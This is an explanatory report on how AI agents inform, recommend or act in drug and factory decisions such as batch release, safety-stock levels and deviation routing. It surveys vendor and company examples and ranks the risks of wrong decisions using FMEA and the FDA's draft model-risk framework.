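# AI Agents in Manufacturing Operations: The Risks and Assurance of Batch Disposition, Safety-Stock and Quality-Escalation Decisions

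## What are batch disposition, safety stock and quality escalation, and what is an AI agent?

Manufacturing operations are the daily work of running a factory, which includes buying materials, making and testing goods, and storing and shipping them. Much of this work consists of decisions that staff repeat hundreds of times a year. Manufacturers have begun to hand some of it to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act in other computer systems.

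Three of these decisions directly affect whether customers get sound goods on time. Batch disposition is the decision to release, reject, rework or hold a defined quantity of product. Setting safety stock means choosing how much stock to hold beyond expected demand, to cover uncertain demand and supply. Quality escalation routing means deciding how serious a sign of trouble is, who must handle it and how soon. A company that uses an agent in any of these decisions needs assurance, meaning the evidence and controls that justify relying on a system for a stated use.

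### One batch of tablets

These decisions are easiest to see in medicine manufacturing, because the law sets out who makes them and what they must look at. The rules for making medicines consistently to standard are called good manufacturing practice (GMP). The US version, in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), is still in force with amendments and covers a batch of tablets from the time its materials arrive at the plant.

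When a drum of active ingredient arrives, warehouse staff check the label and seals and quarantine the drum until the quality unit releases it. The quality unit is the part of a drug manufacturer with the legal duty to approve or reject batches and procedures. The plant must run at least one identity test itself, but it may accept the supplier's report on purity and strength if it periodically checks how reliable that supplier's results are. The first disposition decision, whether to release the drum, therefore comes before anyone makes a tablet. Someone has also already decided how much of the ingredient to keep in stock.

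Production begins with weighing. A second person confirms that the quality unit released the ingredient, that the weight is right and that the container has the correct label. If automated equipment does the weighing, one person is enough. Operators mix the powder, press it into tablets and take samples during the run to check weight, disintegration and how fast the tablets dissolve. Suppose the press drifts and makes overweight tablets for ten minutes before the operator notices, stops it, resets it and writes down what happened. This is a deviation, a recorded departure from an approved procedure, limit or specification. Escalation routing starts when somebody has to judge how much the deviation matters.

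The packed tablets stay in quarantine in the warehouse until the quality unit releases them. Before release, the unit must review the whole batch record, which shows the dates, machines, ingredient lots, weights, test results, yield, labels, any investigation, and the people who did or checked each significant step. If the record contains anything unexplained, such as a yield above the permitted maximum, the plant must investigate, and the investigation must extend to other batches that the same fault may have affected. The quality unit then decides whether to release the batch, which is the decision most people mean by "disposition". Once the batch is released, the warehouse can ship it, oldest stock first, and the planners can count on it.

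### Who decides on a batch

Whoever makes the final decision to release a batch should have no responsibility for production, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015), a set of answers on the rules for drug ingredients.

In the European Union the decision rests on a named professional, the Qualified Person. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) divides release into checking how the plant made and tested the batch, certification by the Qualified Person, and transfer to saleable stock. The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national duties, and that the certification is entered in a register. The Qualified Person may delegate a further 21 points, from supplier audits to finished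 investigations, to trained staff or outside firms. The Qualified Person therefore already relies on other people's work when certifying a batch, and the annex calls for "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". An agent that prepares a batch file would be doing more of this delegated work.

A plant has almost no room for judgement when a batch fails its specification. US rules require the plant to reject it, although it may reprocess the material with the quality unit's approval and test again. Judgement is needed in cases like the drifting press, where the finished tablets pass every test but something went wrong during production. The European Commission lets a Qualified Person consider certifying such a batch if the product and its materials meet their registered specifications. The plant must also have investigated thoroughly and corrected the root cause, and a risk assessment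 must show that the effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

Makers of aircraft parts have more latitude, because a part that doesn't match its drawing may still be usable. A material review board decides, a term that is also common in the car industry, according to eLeaP, a vendor of quality software. The classic description is the US Department of Defense's *Corrective Action and Disposition System for Nonconforming Material* (1986). Quality staff examine the part first and may scrap it if it is obviously unfit, send it for rework, return it to the supplier or apply a repair that the board and the government have approved in advance. Everything else goes to the board, which needs at least a chair from the quality department and an engineer from the organisation that designed the product.

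Rework, repair and "use as is" have exact meanings that an agent would have to follow. Rework removes the fault completely, so that the part matches its drawing. Repair only reduces the fault, and the part still does not match. "Use as is" means accepting a part with a minor fault because it will do its job without changes. NASA's *MSFC Material Review System* (2020) requires the board's approval for both repair and use as is at the Marshall Space Flight Center. The engineers who sign come from whichever disciplines the fault concerns (materials, stress, or mechanical or electrical manufacturing). Boeing (2017) applies the same distinction to its suppliers. A supplier that builds to Boeing's drawings may choose only rework or scrap, and must send any proposal to repair a part or use it as is to Boeing. This makes sense because whether an undersized bracket will hold is a question about the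 design, which is not the supplier's.

### Safety stock and lead time

Lead time is the time from placing an order, or starting production, to having usable stock. Medicines cannot be sold while they are in quarantine, so testing, record review and investigations all lengthen the lead time.

Suppose the tablet plant sells about 100,000 packs a month and needs three months to get from ordering the ingredient to releasing the batch. When the planner places the order, 300,000 packs in stock would cover expected sales until the new batch is ready. But sales may run high, the supplier may ship late, or the quality unit may hold the batch for three weeks over a drifting press. Safety stock is whatever the planner keeps above the 300,000 to cover such problems. Planners commonly calculate it from how much demand and lead time vary and how often the company is willing to run out. Keeping too little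 can leave patients without their medicine, while keeping too much ties up money in packs that may expire on the shelf.

Unlike a batch release, the safety-stock decision belongs to a planner in the supply department, who works from sales history, forecasts, open orders and suppliers' past delivery dates. The US GMP rules in the eCFR neither set the level nor reserve the choice for the quality unit. The setting also stays in force, so after a planner changes one number, the planning software generates orders from it for months. Suppliers respond to those orders, and swings in order size can grow at each step back towards the factory, which is called the bullwhip effect.

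### From a deviation to the right desk

The World Health Organization's guidance note for vaccine makers, *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), gives the most explicit scheme for routing quality signals. Staff who notice an event ask whether it could affect the product or the way the plant makes it, and whether it breaks an approved written procedure or specification. If the answer to both is no, the event is an incident, and staff note it in the batch record or logbook and carry on. If either answer is yes, or there is real doubt, the event is a deviation.

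Deviations are then classified by what they affect and how likely harm is. A minor deviation affects no quality attribute, critical process setting or critical equipment. A major one affects at least one of these but is unlikely to harm patients. A critical one makes harm highly probable. In WHO's examples, the same kind of deviation can be minor or major depending on context. Air pressure outside its limits is minor in a low-grade washing area but major where staff fill sterile product. Similarly, lack of training is a minor deviation when the person is cleaning the warehouse but a major one when they are running sterility tests. The drifting press would probably count as major at least, since a tablet's weight determines its dose. WHO adds that a company could classify any of its examples differently with proper justification, so the scheme still requires judgement.

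The class determines the work that follows. For a minor deviation, staff describe it, correct it, check that the correction worked and file the record. A major or critical deviation also needs a decision on the affected batch, an investigation into the root cause, and corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Resetting the press is a correction, replacing the worn part that made it drift is a corrective action, and replacing the same part on presses that have not yet drifted is a preventive action. Investigators tend to name human error as the cause, and the European Commission's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013) requires them to justify that finding and make sure they have not overlooked a fault in the process or the system.

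Two features of this scheme matter for automation. First, routing a deviation requires the history of earlier ones, because a minor deviation that keeps recurring can become a major one, and the latest report alone won't show that. Second, doing nothing counts as a decision. When a customer complains that a drug may have failed its specification, the rules in the eCFR require the quality unit to review the complaint. If no investigation follows, the file must give the reason and name the person responsible for that choice.

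The three decisions also affect each other. A deviation wrongly filed as minor can reach the batch reviewer without being investigated. A deviation filed as major may put the batch on hold, which lengthens the lead time and uses up some of the safety stock.

### The systems an agent would read and write

Most of these records sit in three kinds of software. The manufacturing execution system tracks work on the factory floor and builds the record of what operators did. The planning system, often called enterprise resource planning (ERP), handles purchasing, inventory and production schedules. The quality management system holds the deviations, investigations, corrective actions and complaints. ISA-95, a standard model of the layers of factory software, puts planning in the top layer and execution, including quality testing, in the one below, as reproduced in a presentation by the International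 Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE).

For the drifting press, an agent might read the tablet weights in the execution system, search the quality system for earlier problems with the same machine, open a deviation there, and block the batch in the planning system. The last two steps are writes, and writes have physical consequences. Blocking the batch, for example, means the lorry leaves without those pallets.

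### Rule, classifier, language model, agent

Factories automated decisions long before AI. For example, a fixed rule might stop a press whenever a sample's weight is more than five percent off target. A person writes the rule, anybody can read it, and the same input always gives the same result.

A trained classifier learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers feed it thousands of past deviations, each labelled with the class that quality staff gave it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches those labels well. The model then predicts a class for each new deviation, often with a confidence score. PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectors, and the European Commission consulted jointly on *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft guideline on AI in medicines manufacturing. The draft covers models that learned their function from data rather than being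 explicitly programmed. For critical applications, which are those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would accept only models that do not change during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It suggests considering an "undecided" flag instead of a guess when confidence is very low.

A language model is an AI model that is trained on text and produces text. It builds an answer piece by piece. The software usually picks each piece partly at random, using probabilities the model computes, so the same input can give different outputs. But a language model can do a range of tasks that nobody could write rules for, such as turning an operator's hasty note into a structured deviation report or summarising forty pages of investigation. The draft would keep language models out of critical applications, though EMA's *Good manufacturing practice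 multistakeholder workshop* (2026) shows that the agency was still weighing that exclusion in mid-2026.

An AI agent usually contains a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the quality system or opening a case. The model's output names an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the goal is met or a limit stops the run. The agent's tools can include rules and classifiers, and a rule can also sit outside the loop as a guardrail that blocks or caps certain actions. Unlike a wrong sentence in a bare language model's summary, which has no effect until someone reads it, a wrong step in the loop may change a record before anyone sees it, and the next step starts from that error. PIC/S does not define an agent, and its draft's general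 definition of AI only mentions "varying levels of autonomy".

### Four degrees of delegation

This report classifies agents by what happens between their output and the change in the factory's records, because "autonomy" alone is too vague to design controls around. Four degrees of autonomy cover most cases.

| Degree | Batch disposition | Safety stock | Quality signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent informs | Lists gaps and open deviations in the batch record | Reports that a supplier's deliveries have slowed | Gathers earlier cases from the same machine |
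| The agent recommends | Proposes release or hold; a reviewer decides and makes the entry | Proposes a new level; a planner decides and enters it | Proposes a class and a handler; quality staff decide and assign the case |
| The agent acts after approval | Prepares the status change and makes it once an authorised person approves | Prepares the new setting and enters it once a planner approves | Prepares the case and sends it once quality staff approve |
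| The agent acts alone | Places or lifts a hold | Changes the setting | Opens, classifies and assigns the case |

The two middle degrees are both forms of "human in the loop", in which a person decides after seeing the system's output. A recommendation takes more effort to act on, because somebody has to enter it in the system before anything changes, whereas an approval may be a single click on work that is already complete. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug maker's tool that made recommendations. The tool read the description of an incident, put a few questions to the person reporting it, and proposed a risk class and text for the corrective action. Each proposed class then went to the quality team for approval.

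An agent can have a different degree of autonomy for each action. It might place holds alone, recommend releases and only report stock levels. A product's label can therefore mislead. For example, an agent that reads every incoming complaint and forwards the serious ones to the quality team with a recommendation is also acting alone when it leaves the others in the queue.

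## Where do AI agents make or prepare these decisions today?

Most of the AI agents that manufacturers described publicly in 2025 and 2026 provide information or recommendations, and a person then decides. There is no public evidence of an agent releasing a batch of medicine on its own. The clearest report of an agent acting on its own comes from a retailer, which uses it to restock shops. Software vendors advertise far more independent agents. The source of each account matters because vendors also supply many of the accounts of actual use.

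The drug maker Bayer has an agent that fetches production reports on request at a regulated medicines plant, where staff used to enter the clean room to get them. According to IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, the plant had recorded 15 years of process data in a historian, a database of time-stamped equipment readings. The agent can access this data only through a set of query tools that Bayer's team built, each of which fixes what data it can request and with which settings. The engineer who led the work had originally installed the historian and knew how its data was organised. The tools only fetch data, so the agent only supplies information.

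IIoT World based this account on interviews with two executives of HighByte, which supplied the connecting software and sponsored the article. The article quotes nobody from Bayer and gives no error rate. According to the article, the agent's answers improved over the past year as the underlying language models got better. This helps the plant, but it also means the agent's behaviour changed while people were relying on it.

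### Checking batch records

The biotechnology company Enveda has published better measurements. It worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to develop software that looks for problems in manufacturing records. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) describes a test on 1,061 pages of records from the production of a drug for mid-stage clinical trials. Four internal reviewers and some outside consultants checked the same pages. Across several runs, the software found all 11 actionable issues that the people had found. In one timed run, it also flagged seven more, which Enveda's team considered relevant and resolved with the manufacturer. That run took just under three hours, including the time people spent judging the flags, compared with almost 26 hours for the four reviewers. The software misread one handwritten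 note but marked it for checking.

The result is promising, but it comes from a single set of records. "Across several runs" does not make clear whether any one run found all 11 issues. The seven extra issues also show that the human review was incomplete, so nobody knows how many problems both sides missed. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) presents Enveda as one of six partners in its drug development work.

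The software could not do much damage by itself because it worked on read-only copies, while the official records stayed in Enveda's validated document system. Enveda's staff decide whether a flag matters, how to resolve it and whether the record is ready to use, so the checker is at the "inform" level of the delegation scale.

Many plants could not use such a checker yet, because their records are on paper. PharmaSource, an outlet covering contract drug manufacturing, and the software vendor MasterControl surveyed more than 50 contract manufacturers worldwide in 2025–26. Only 27 percent had integrated electronic batch records. Answers depend heavily on the question, though. In MasterControl's own research, fewer than 1 percent of respondents said they still ran undigitised operations. According to PharmaSource's *Agentic AI x Pharma Manufacturing*, when a MasterControl speaker asks conference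 audiences who still has paper on the shop floor, everyone raises a hand.

MasterControl has tried to close this gap with agents. Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026), in *From Paper to Structured JSON*, describe a workflow that splits a scanned batch record into chunks, uses a language model to extract the contents of each, then merges and checks the results. They tested it on three real records of 15 to 66 pages and calculated confidence scores of 82 to 89 percent. These scores combine several measures of how completely the workflow captured the record, and are not error rates. On the record with the highest score, the workflow preserved every calculation and unit, but its accuracy for individual fields was only 79 percent. A reviewer working from the converted version would need to know which fields might be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues leave quality decisions that affect patients to people.

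Several vendors sell agents for the next step, judging whether a batch is ready for release. Jade Global's *HLS Batch Review Copilot* (2026) searches planning, laboratory, execution and quality systems for gaps, risks and missing approvals. Aizon's *Accelerating Batch Release With Agentic AI* (2026) advertises a cut in release time from weeks to days, with people validating the output. The consultancy USDM offers help with exceptions in batch records "without touching release or disposition authority" (*Manufacturing operations*).

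The consultancy ZS goes furthest, describing in Technology Record's *Issue 38* (2025) a chain of agents that collects manufacturing data, compares the batch with expected standards, organises the review and recommends a disposition. Hegde and Jha (2025) write in *Building AI agents for drug manufacturing* that ZS is testing what happens to a job when AI makes the decisions. Although ZS talks about AI as the decision-maker, the agents it describes only recommend a disposition, so they are still assistants.

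Redmond reports in *Pharma 4.0™ and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that regulators on a conference panel in December 2025 said they had not yet inspected high-risk AI used in batch-release decisions. The summary is informal, and the agencies did not vet it. Redmond takes the remark as a sign of slow uptake. It probably is, though inspectors only see the plants they visit, and the remark is now a year old.

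### Investigating and routing quality problems

Fujifilm Biotechnologies, which makes medicines for other companies, uses a language model to help staff investigate deviations. Mike Tomasco, the company's chief digital and information officer, described it at a conference in November 2026 (Health Data Management, *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations*, 2026). The software searches roughly two decades of records, suggests root causes and helps staff write more consistent reports. Consistency matters because different shifts and sites may use different words for the same event, which makes earlier cases hard to find. Investigators check the evidence and close the case. Tomasco gave no figures for the suggestions' error rate or the time saved.

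In *AI and the digitalisation of pharma manufacturing* (Tyer, 2026), executives from Fujifilm, Thermo Fisher and Recipharm describe how contract manufacturers use AI, so interest extends beyond one firm. Fujifilm's example helps with investigation but does not decide how serious a deviation is. The European drug maker's tool in Bhandari's column comes closer to routing, since it proposes a risk class that the quality team then approves.

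Commercial products offer similar help. *Quality Agent*, from the software vendor Apprentice, sorts the exceptions in a production run by risk and suggests which to close and which to escalate. Quality staff accept or reject each suggestion. Apprentice advertises up to 80 percent faster batch review. If most of the time saved comes from staff accepting suggestions with a click, the agent is closer to acting after approval than to recommending.

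The review agent in ZS's chain appears to act without waiting for approval. It triggers notifications, packages the quality history and manages approvals through email and links between systems. These notifications can determine who looks at a problem and how soon. Companies may well hand over such routing to agents before any decision they would call a quality decision.

Uptake is faster for documents. Redmond reports that drug companies are quickly adopting generative AI to summarise deviations and support other paperwork, and describes the regulatory risk as lower. Some risk remains. In a warning letter quoted by Exponent (2026), the FDA cited the drug company Purolea over its reliance on an AI agent.

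### Restocking and supply

The strongest public claim of an agent acting alone is about Walmart. *AI Agents E-Commerce Saves Costs at Walmart, General Mills* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's replenishment agent manages inventory across its US stores without sign-off on each decision. The source is a small news site rather than Walmart itself, so the claim still needs confirmation.

Even if the account is right, it is weak evidence about factories. Replenishment means deciding what to order now, and an agent can place every order alone while using a safety-stock level that a planner chose. A shop can also usually restock from a warehouse within days, while the tablet plant in the earlier example needs three months.

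Microsoft runs more than 25 agents in its own supply chain to detect freight errors and prevent shortages, according to *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow* (Blake, 2026). Preventing a shortage could mean warning a planner, or it could mean placing an order, which delegates much more to the agent. The chemicals company Dow uses separate agents on freight invoices, where a mistake costs money but does not directly change what the factory makes or how much stock it holds.

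Public examples from car, aircraft and food factories are harder to find, and none is as detailed as Enveda's. Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that most supply chains still depend on people to interpret the software's output and to act across systems that do not connect. Metzger leads industry AI at SAP, which sells agents for this work, so he has little reason to understate companies' progress.

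### What SAP and Rockwell sell

SAP is one of the largest sellers of planning software. Its *Manufacturing Assistant* describes a group of agents that monitors disruptions in real time and coordinates the response across materials, quality and inventory. The listed tasks include "Autonomous execution (option for HITL)" of corrective processes for quality, scheduling and workforce. HITL stands for human in the loop. The product can therefore carry out a corrective process without human approval unless the customer chooses to require it.

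SAP describes the individual agents in more modest terms. It says two of the four recommend changes to schedules, shifts and tasks, and a third supports safety staff by identifying hazards and recommending controls. The fourth reviews production data and compliance requirements to create and optimise inspection plans. It deserves attention from quality staff because an inspection plan determines which faults a plant will look for. For stock, SAP points to a separate planning assistant that helps planners create, adjust and review plans. SAP does not mention releasing a batch or changing a safety-stock level without a planner in any of these descriptions.

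Rockwell Automation makes industrial control equipment and sells the Plex manufacturing execution system. Its *Agentic AI in Manufacturing* describes quality agents that can identify likely causes of a deviation, then either recommend a correction or adjust the process automatically. It also describes supply chain agents that continuously optimise replenishment, deliveries and production schedules. In the main example, agents respond to an urgent order at a car maker by checking the request, reassigning capacity, confirming that parts will arrive in time and verifying the inspection requirements. Rockwell doesn't name the car maker or give results from a real plant.

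Rockwell Automation proposes a more cautious roadmap with five steps: manufacturers connect their equipment, build a common set of data, integrate their workflows, use agents for a few selected jobs, and only then expand autonomous decisions "as confidence and governance mature". Rockwell also says that many manufacturers still have disconnected older systems, which puts them near the start of the roadmap.

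HighByte also sells a level of autonomy that it does not fully trust. Its agent for configuring data connections has manual, assisted and fully autonomous modes. In the assisted mode, the agent proposes changes covering roughly 80 percent of the configuration work, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. Asked about the autonomous mode, HighByte's chief technology officer told IIoT World, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

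The table compares the most independent use that anyone has reported with the most independent use on offer.

| Decision | Reported in use | Offered by vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Batch disposition | Informs: Enveda's checker flags problems in batch records | Recommends: ZS's agents propose a disposition |
| Quality signal | Recommends: a European drug maker's tool proposes a risk class | Acts alone: SAP's agents run corrective processes, with human approval optional |
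| Stock | Acts alone: Walmart's agent restocks shops, according to Cross | Acts alone: Rockwell Automation's agents optimise replenishment within set limits |

Vendors are most careful about batch disposition, where the law specifies who must decide. They promise that agents can act much more independently in correcting quality problems and managing stock. The right-hand column shows what is for sale, but not that the products work as described.

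### What drug makers tell regulators and survey firms

Drug makers also meet regulators to discuss their plans before using a new technology. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the uses that companies have raised in these meetings. The manufacturing entries include automated visual inspection, maintenance prediction, process simulation and robots for sterile areas. One model uses a product's first release tests, without long-term stability data, to predict how the product will hold up over its shelf life. Most of these are predictive models or classifiers rather than agents.

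No entry in the European Medicines Agency's list describes an agent that releases batches, sets safety stock or routes deviations. One new entry from 2025 could cover such agents, since it refers only broadly to companies using or exploring AI to support manufacturing and supply. The agency does not present the list as complete.

*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the drug industry's international trade body, IFPMA, gives similar examples and adds language models that draft reports for trained staff to check. Its closest example to an automatic quality decision is visual inspection. Some countries require plants to inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine, and older inspection software wrongly rejects many good ones. A trained image model can reduce those false rejects, but it classifies one container at a time, and the quality unit still has to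 decide on the batch.

Two industry surveys add little about agents because their figures do not measure how many plants let an agent change a stock level or close a deviation without approval. Redmond cites one by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering in which nearly 30 percent of companies remained "stuck in pilot mode" with digital technology, but gives neither the sample size nor the question. The software vendor Octave ran the other with the research firm Forrester and reported it in European Pharmaceutical Review. They asked European drug manufacturers what they would invest in over the next twelve months. Predictive maintenance came first with 65 percent, followed by machine learning and plain-language interfaces with 61 percent each. Octave does not give the sample size either, and its figures are for planned investment, not use.

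## Which decisions carry the most risk?

Software vendors give agents the least freedom over batch release and much more over safety stock and quality escalation. Whether that makes sense depends on which errors do the most damage. Drug makers already rank the risks of machines, suppliers and cleaning procedures, and the same methods work for decisions that an agent prepares or makes.

The common starting point is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on technical rules. It defines harm as damage to health, including damage from a loss of product quality or availability. Financial losses therefore count only if they lead to patient harm. Since medicine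 shortages can harm patients, as contaminated tablets can, safety-stock decisions belong in the same ranking as batch release.

A risk assessment starts by asking what might go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Some methods also ask how likely staff are to notice the problem. The assessment should be more formal when the company knows little about the hazard, the decision matters a lot for quality, or the subject is complex. A company knows little about how a new agent fails, so even a modest task may need a formal assessment by people from several departments. The European Medicines Agency does not accept a shortage of resources as a reason for a less formal assessment.

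Some decisions need no new assessment because a rule already settles them. For example, a manufacturer cannot release a batch that fails its specification, however low its risk score. Ranking decisions by risk matters for judgement calls, such as what to do about the drifting press.

### Scoring failures

The best-known ranking method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team breaks a process into steps and lists the ways each step can fail, along with the cause, effect and existing checks for each failure. For example, a worn part might cause the tablet press to make overweight tablets, which would contain too high a dose. The existing check might be an operator weighing samples during the run.

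The team then usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection runs in the direction that newcomers don't expect, because a 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. (The ICH guideline calls the scored version FMECA, with a C for "criticality", but many factories call both versions FMEA.) Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

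risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team works on the failures with the highest numbers first, which can put a milder failure ahead of a deadly one. Suppose one failure could kill a patient (scored 10) but is rare (2) and fairly easy to catch (3). Multiplied together, these scores give 60. A milder failure that scores 4 on all three gets 64.

That order might be right, but the multiplication can't establish it. The scores are ordinal, which means they give an order without distances, like finishing places in a race. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, as multiplication assumes. If the team had labelled its top severity grade 12 instead of 10, the grades would be in the same order and nothing in the factory would have changed, yet the deadly failure would score 72 and overtake the milder one. A ranking that depends on an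 arbitrary choice of labels is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do.

Multiplying the scores also treats the three scales as interchangeable. A rare, deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets the same 60 as a constant nuisance with scores of 2, 10 and 3. The European Medicines Agency's guideline lists badly designed scoring scales among the things that make risk assessments subjective. The risk priority number is still useful for a quick first sort, as long as somebody looks separately at every failure with a very high severity.

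In 2019 the US and German car industry trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with action priority tables. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but they then look up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. For a high priority, the team must either improve the controls or record why the existing ones are enough.

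The table can reverse the order given by multiplying the scores. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 5 has a product of 100 and gets a medium priority, while one with scores of 4, 5 and 6 has a product of 120 and gets a low one. However, the table doesn't always put the deadlier failure first. The original pair, 10-2-3 and 4-4-4, both get a low priority, because a rare failure that the existing checks would probably catch doesn't urgently need more controls. The priority of a severe failure depends heavily on whether anybody would notice it in time. If the checks get worse and the detection score rises from 3 to 7, the deadly failure moves from low to high priority.

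### How much the decision depends on the model

FMEA has no separate score for how much a decision relies on AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to rate this in its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which divides model risk into two components. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence compared with the other evidence behind the decision. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of harm if the decision is wrong, whoever or whatever made it. The higher the model risk, the more evidence the company should have that the model works.

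The FDA's manufacturing example is an injectable drug in multidose vials. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for instance if a nurse cannot draw the full labelled amount, so the consequence is high. But the plant also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. Because the model isn't the only basis for release, the FDA rates its influence as low. High consequence and low influence give a medium model risk.

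The example relies heavily on the sample check. Suppose the filling machine underfills one vial in 1,000, the model misses all of them, and the plant measures 50 vials per batch. The sample has about a 5 percent chance of including an underfilled vial. It would reveal a machine that underfills every vial, but it would rarely reveal an occasional fault, which is what checking every vial is supposed to find. A second source of evidence lowers a model's influence only if it can catch the errors the model makes.

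The same caution applies to human review of an agent's work. An agent that only lists gaps in a batch record should have less influence than one that closes cases by itself, but if reviewers look only at the listed gaps, it has a high influence over the rest of the record. IFPMA warns that human oversight may erode as staff get used to accepting AI output without a thorough check, and that the human-like output of language models may make this more common. To judge an agent's influence, a company therefore needs to find out how often reviewers disagree with it and whether they look at anything it did not flag, which an organisation chart does not show.

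A model's influence also depends on how the plant uses it. IFPMA gives the example of a digital twin, a software model of a production process. The same twin carries a different risk when it is used to schedule production runs than when it is part of the system that controls the process. Arif Azad, a director of engineering validation at Pfizer, takes a similar view in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*. He would accept lighter controls for a tool that only organises information, but expects more of tools that work on live data because their output may influence a quality decision immediately.

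Stock decisions do not fit neatly into the FDA's draft framework. The draft excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows and resource allocation, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. For a medicine that patients cannot replace, it's hard to argue that the stock level has no effect on their safety, because under the ICH guideline, which the FDA has also adopted, a loss of availability can be a harm. A planner could still easily read the exclusion as covering safety stock. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether the framework applies.

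The framework is not final. In mid-2026 the FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still called it a draft, and Drug Discovery News marked it as "still pending finalization". There has been no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could use another approach that meets the law. *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026* reports that the agency has also put a document on AI and quality in drug manufacturing on its list of possible guidance for the year, but the list doesn't commit the agency to publishing anything. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, which makes the timing harder to predict. The acting commissioner has said that AI remains a top priority.

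### Six decisions compared

The table applies these ideas to medicines. Each row assumes the decision was wrong, and the entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Wrong decision | Severity | Reversibility | Time to discovery | Units affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a bad batch | Up to death | Easy before shipping; afterwards a recall, too late for doses already taken | Weeks to months, often through complaints | One batch |
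| Rejecting a good batch | Usually only cost; a shortage if stock is thin | Easy until the plant destroys the batch | Possibly never, since few people re-examine rejected goods | One batch |
| Lowering safety stock too far | Usually lost sales; missed treatment if there is no substitute | The setting takes seconds to restore, the stock a full lead time | At the next delay or rise in demand, perhaps months later | All sales during the gap |
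| Raising safety stock too far | Tied-up money and expired packs | Orders can stop, but surplus packs remain | Weeks to months, as stock builds up | All surplus packs |
| Closing or downgrading a real quality signal | As bad as the fault behind it, up to death | Staff can reopen the case, but only if they learn of the error | When the fault recurs or a patient complains | Every batch with the fault |
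| Changing a process setting wrongly | From nothing to death | The setting is easy to restore; the units already made are not | Minutes if a test measures the effect, months if none does | Everything made since the change |

A sensible order, from most to least risky, is closing or downgrading a quality signal, releasing a batch, changing a process setting, lowering safety stock, rejecting a batch, and raising safety stock. This assumes a person still decides on each release, as the law requires for medicines, while the agent can take the other actions by itself.

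Decisions about quality signals arguably carry more risk than release decisions. One worn part can affect every batch that goes through the press, so one wrongly closed case can lead to several false releases, meaning releases of batches that should have been held or rejected. The person who reviews each batch may well see the closed case, but is less likely to take a second look because it is labelled "minor". Many quality managers would still rank release decisions first, because a false release sends bad product directly to patients.

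In the car industry's table, two errors that are equally severe and equally rare can get different priorities if one is harder to detect. Suppose an agent wrongly recommends releasing one batch and wrongly closes a complaint about another. Either error could kill a patient, so both have a severity of 10, and both are rare, with an occurrence of 2. If a careful reviewer would probably catch the wrong release, its detection score might be 3 and its priority low. If nobody reads closed complaints, the detection score for the wrong closure might be 9, which makes its priority high. These scores are only illustrations, but the difference in detection is real in any plant that reviews every batch and seldom reopens a complaint.

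Process settings come third. A wrong setting can do as much harm as a false release, but the plant usually has several chances to find the error. If an agent adjusts the press and the tablets come out too heavy, the next weight check should show it. Cutting safety stock ranks lower because it does no harm until something else goes wrong, and for most products customers can buy an equivalent. Rejecting a good batch wastes money and uses up stock, but it never puts bad product on the market. Raising safety stock comes last because the usual result is extra expense and waste.

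Vendors are right to keep people in charge of batch release, but this ranking suggests that quality signals need at least as much protection, and they don't always get it. SAP, for example, makes human approval optional when its agents run corrective processes for quality.

### When the order changes

Batch release would carry the most risk if an agent could release batches without a person, because no one would be left to catch an error before it reached the patient. Release would also rank first in a plant where a second person regularly rereads a good share of closed cases.

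Process settings are among the riskiest decisions when later tests can't detect their effects, and sterilisation is the clearest example. If an agent shortens a heating cycle and a few vials in every thousand stay contaminated, a test on a small sample will probably miss them, for the same reason that the sample of 50 vials would miss occasional underfilling. A setting that only affects the colour of a carton ranks near the bottom for risk.

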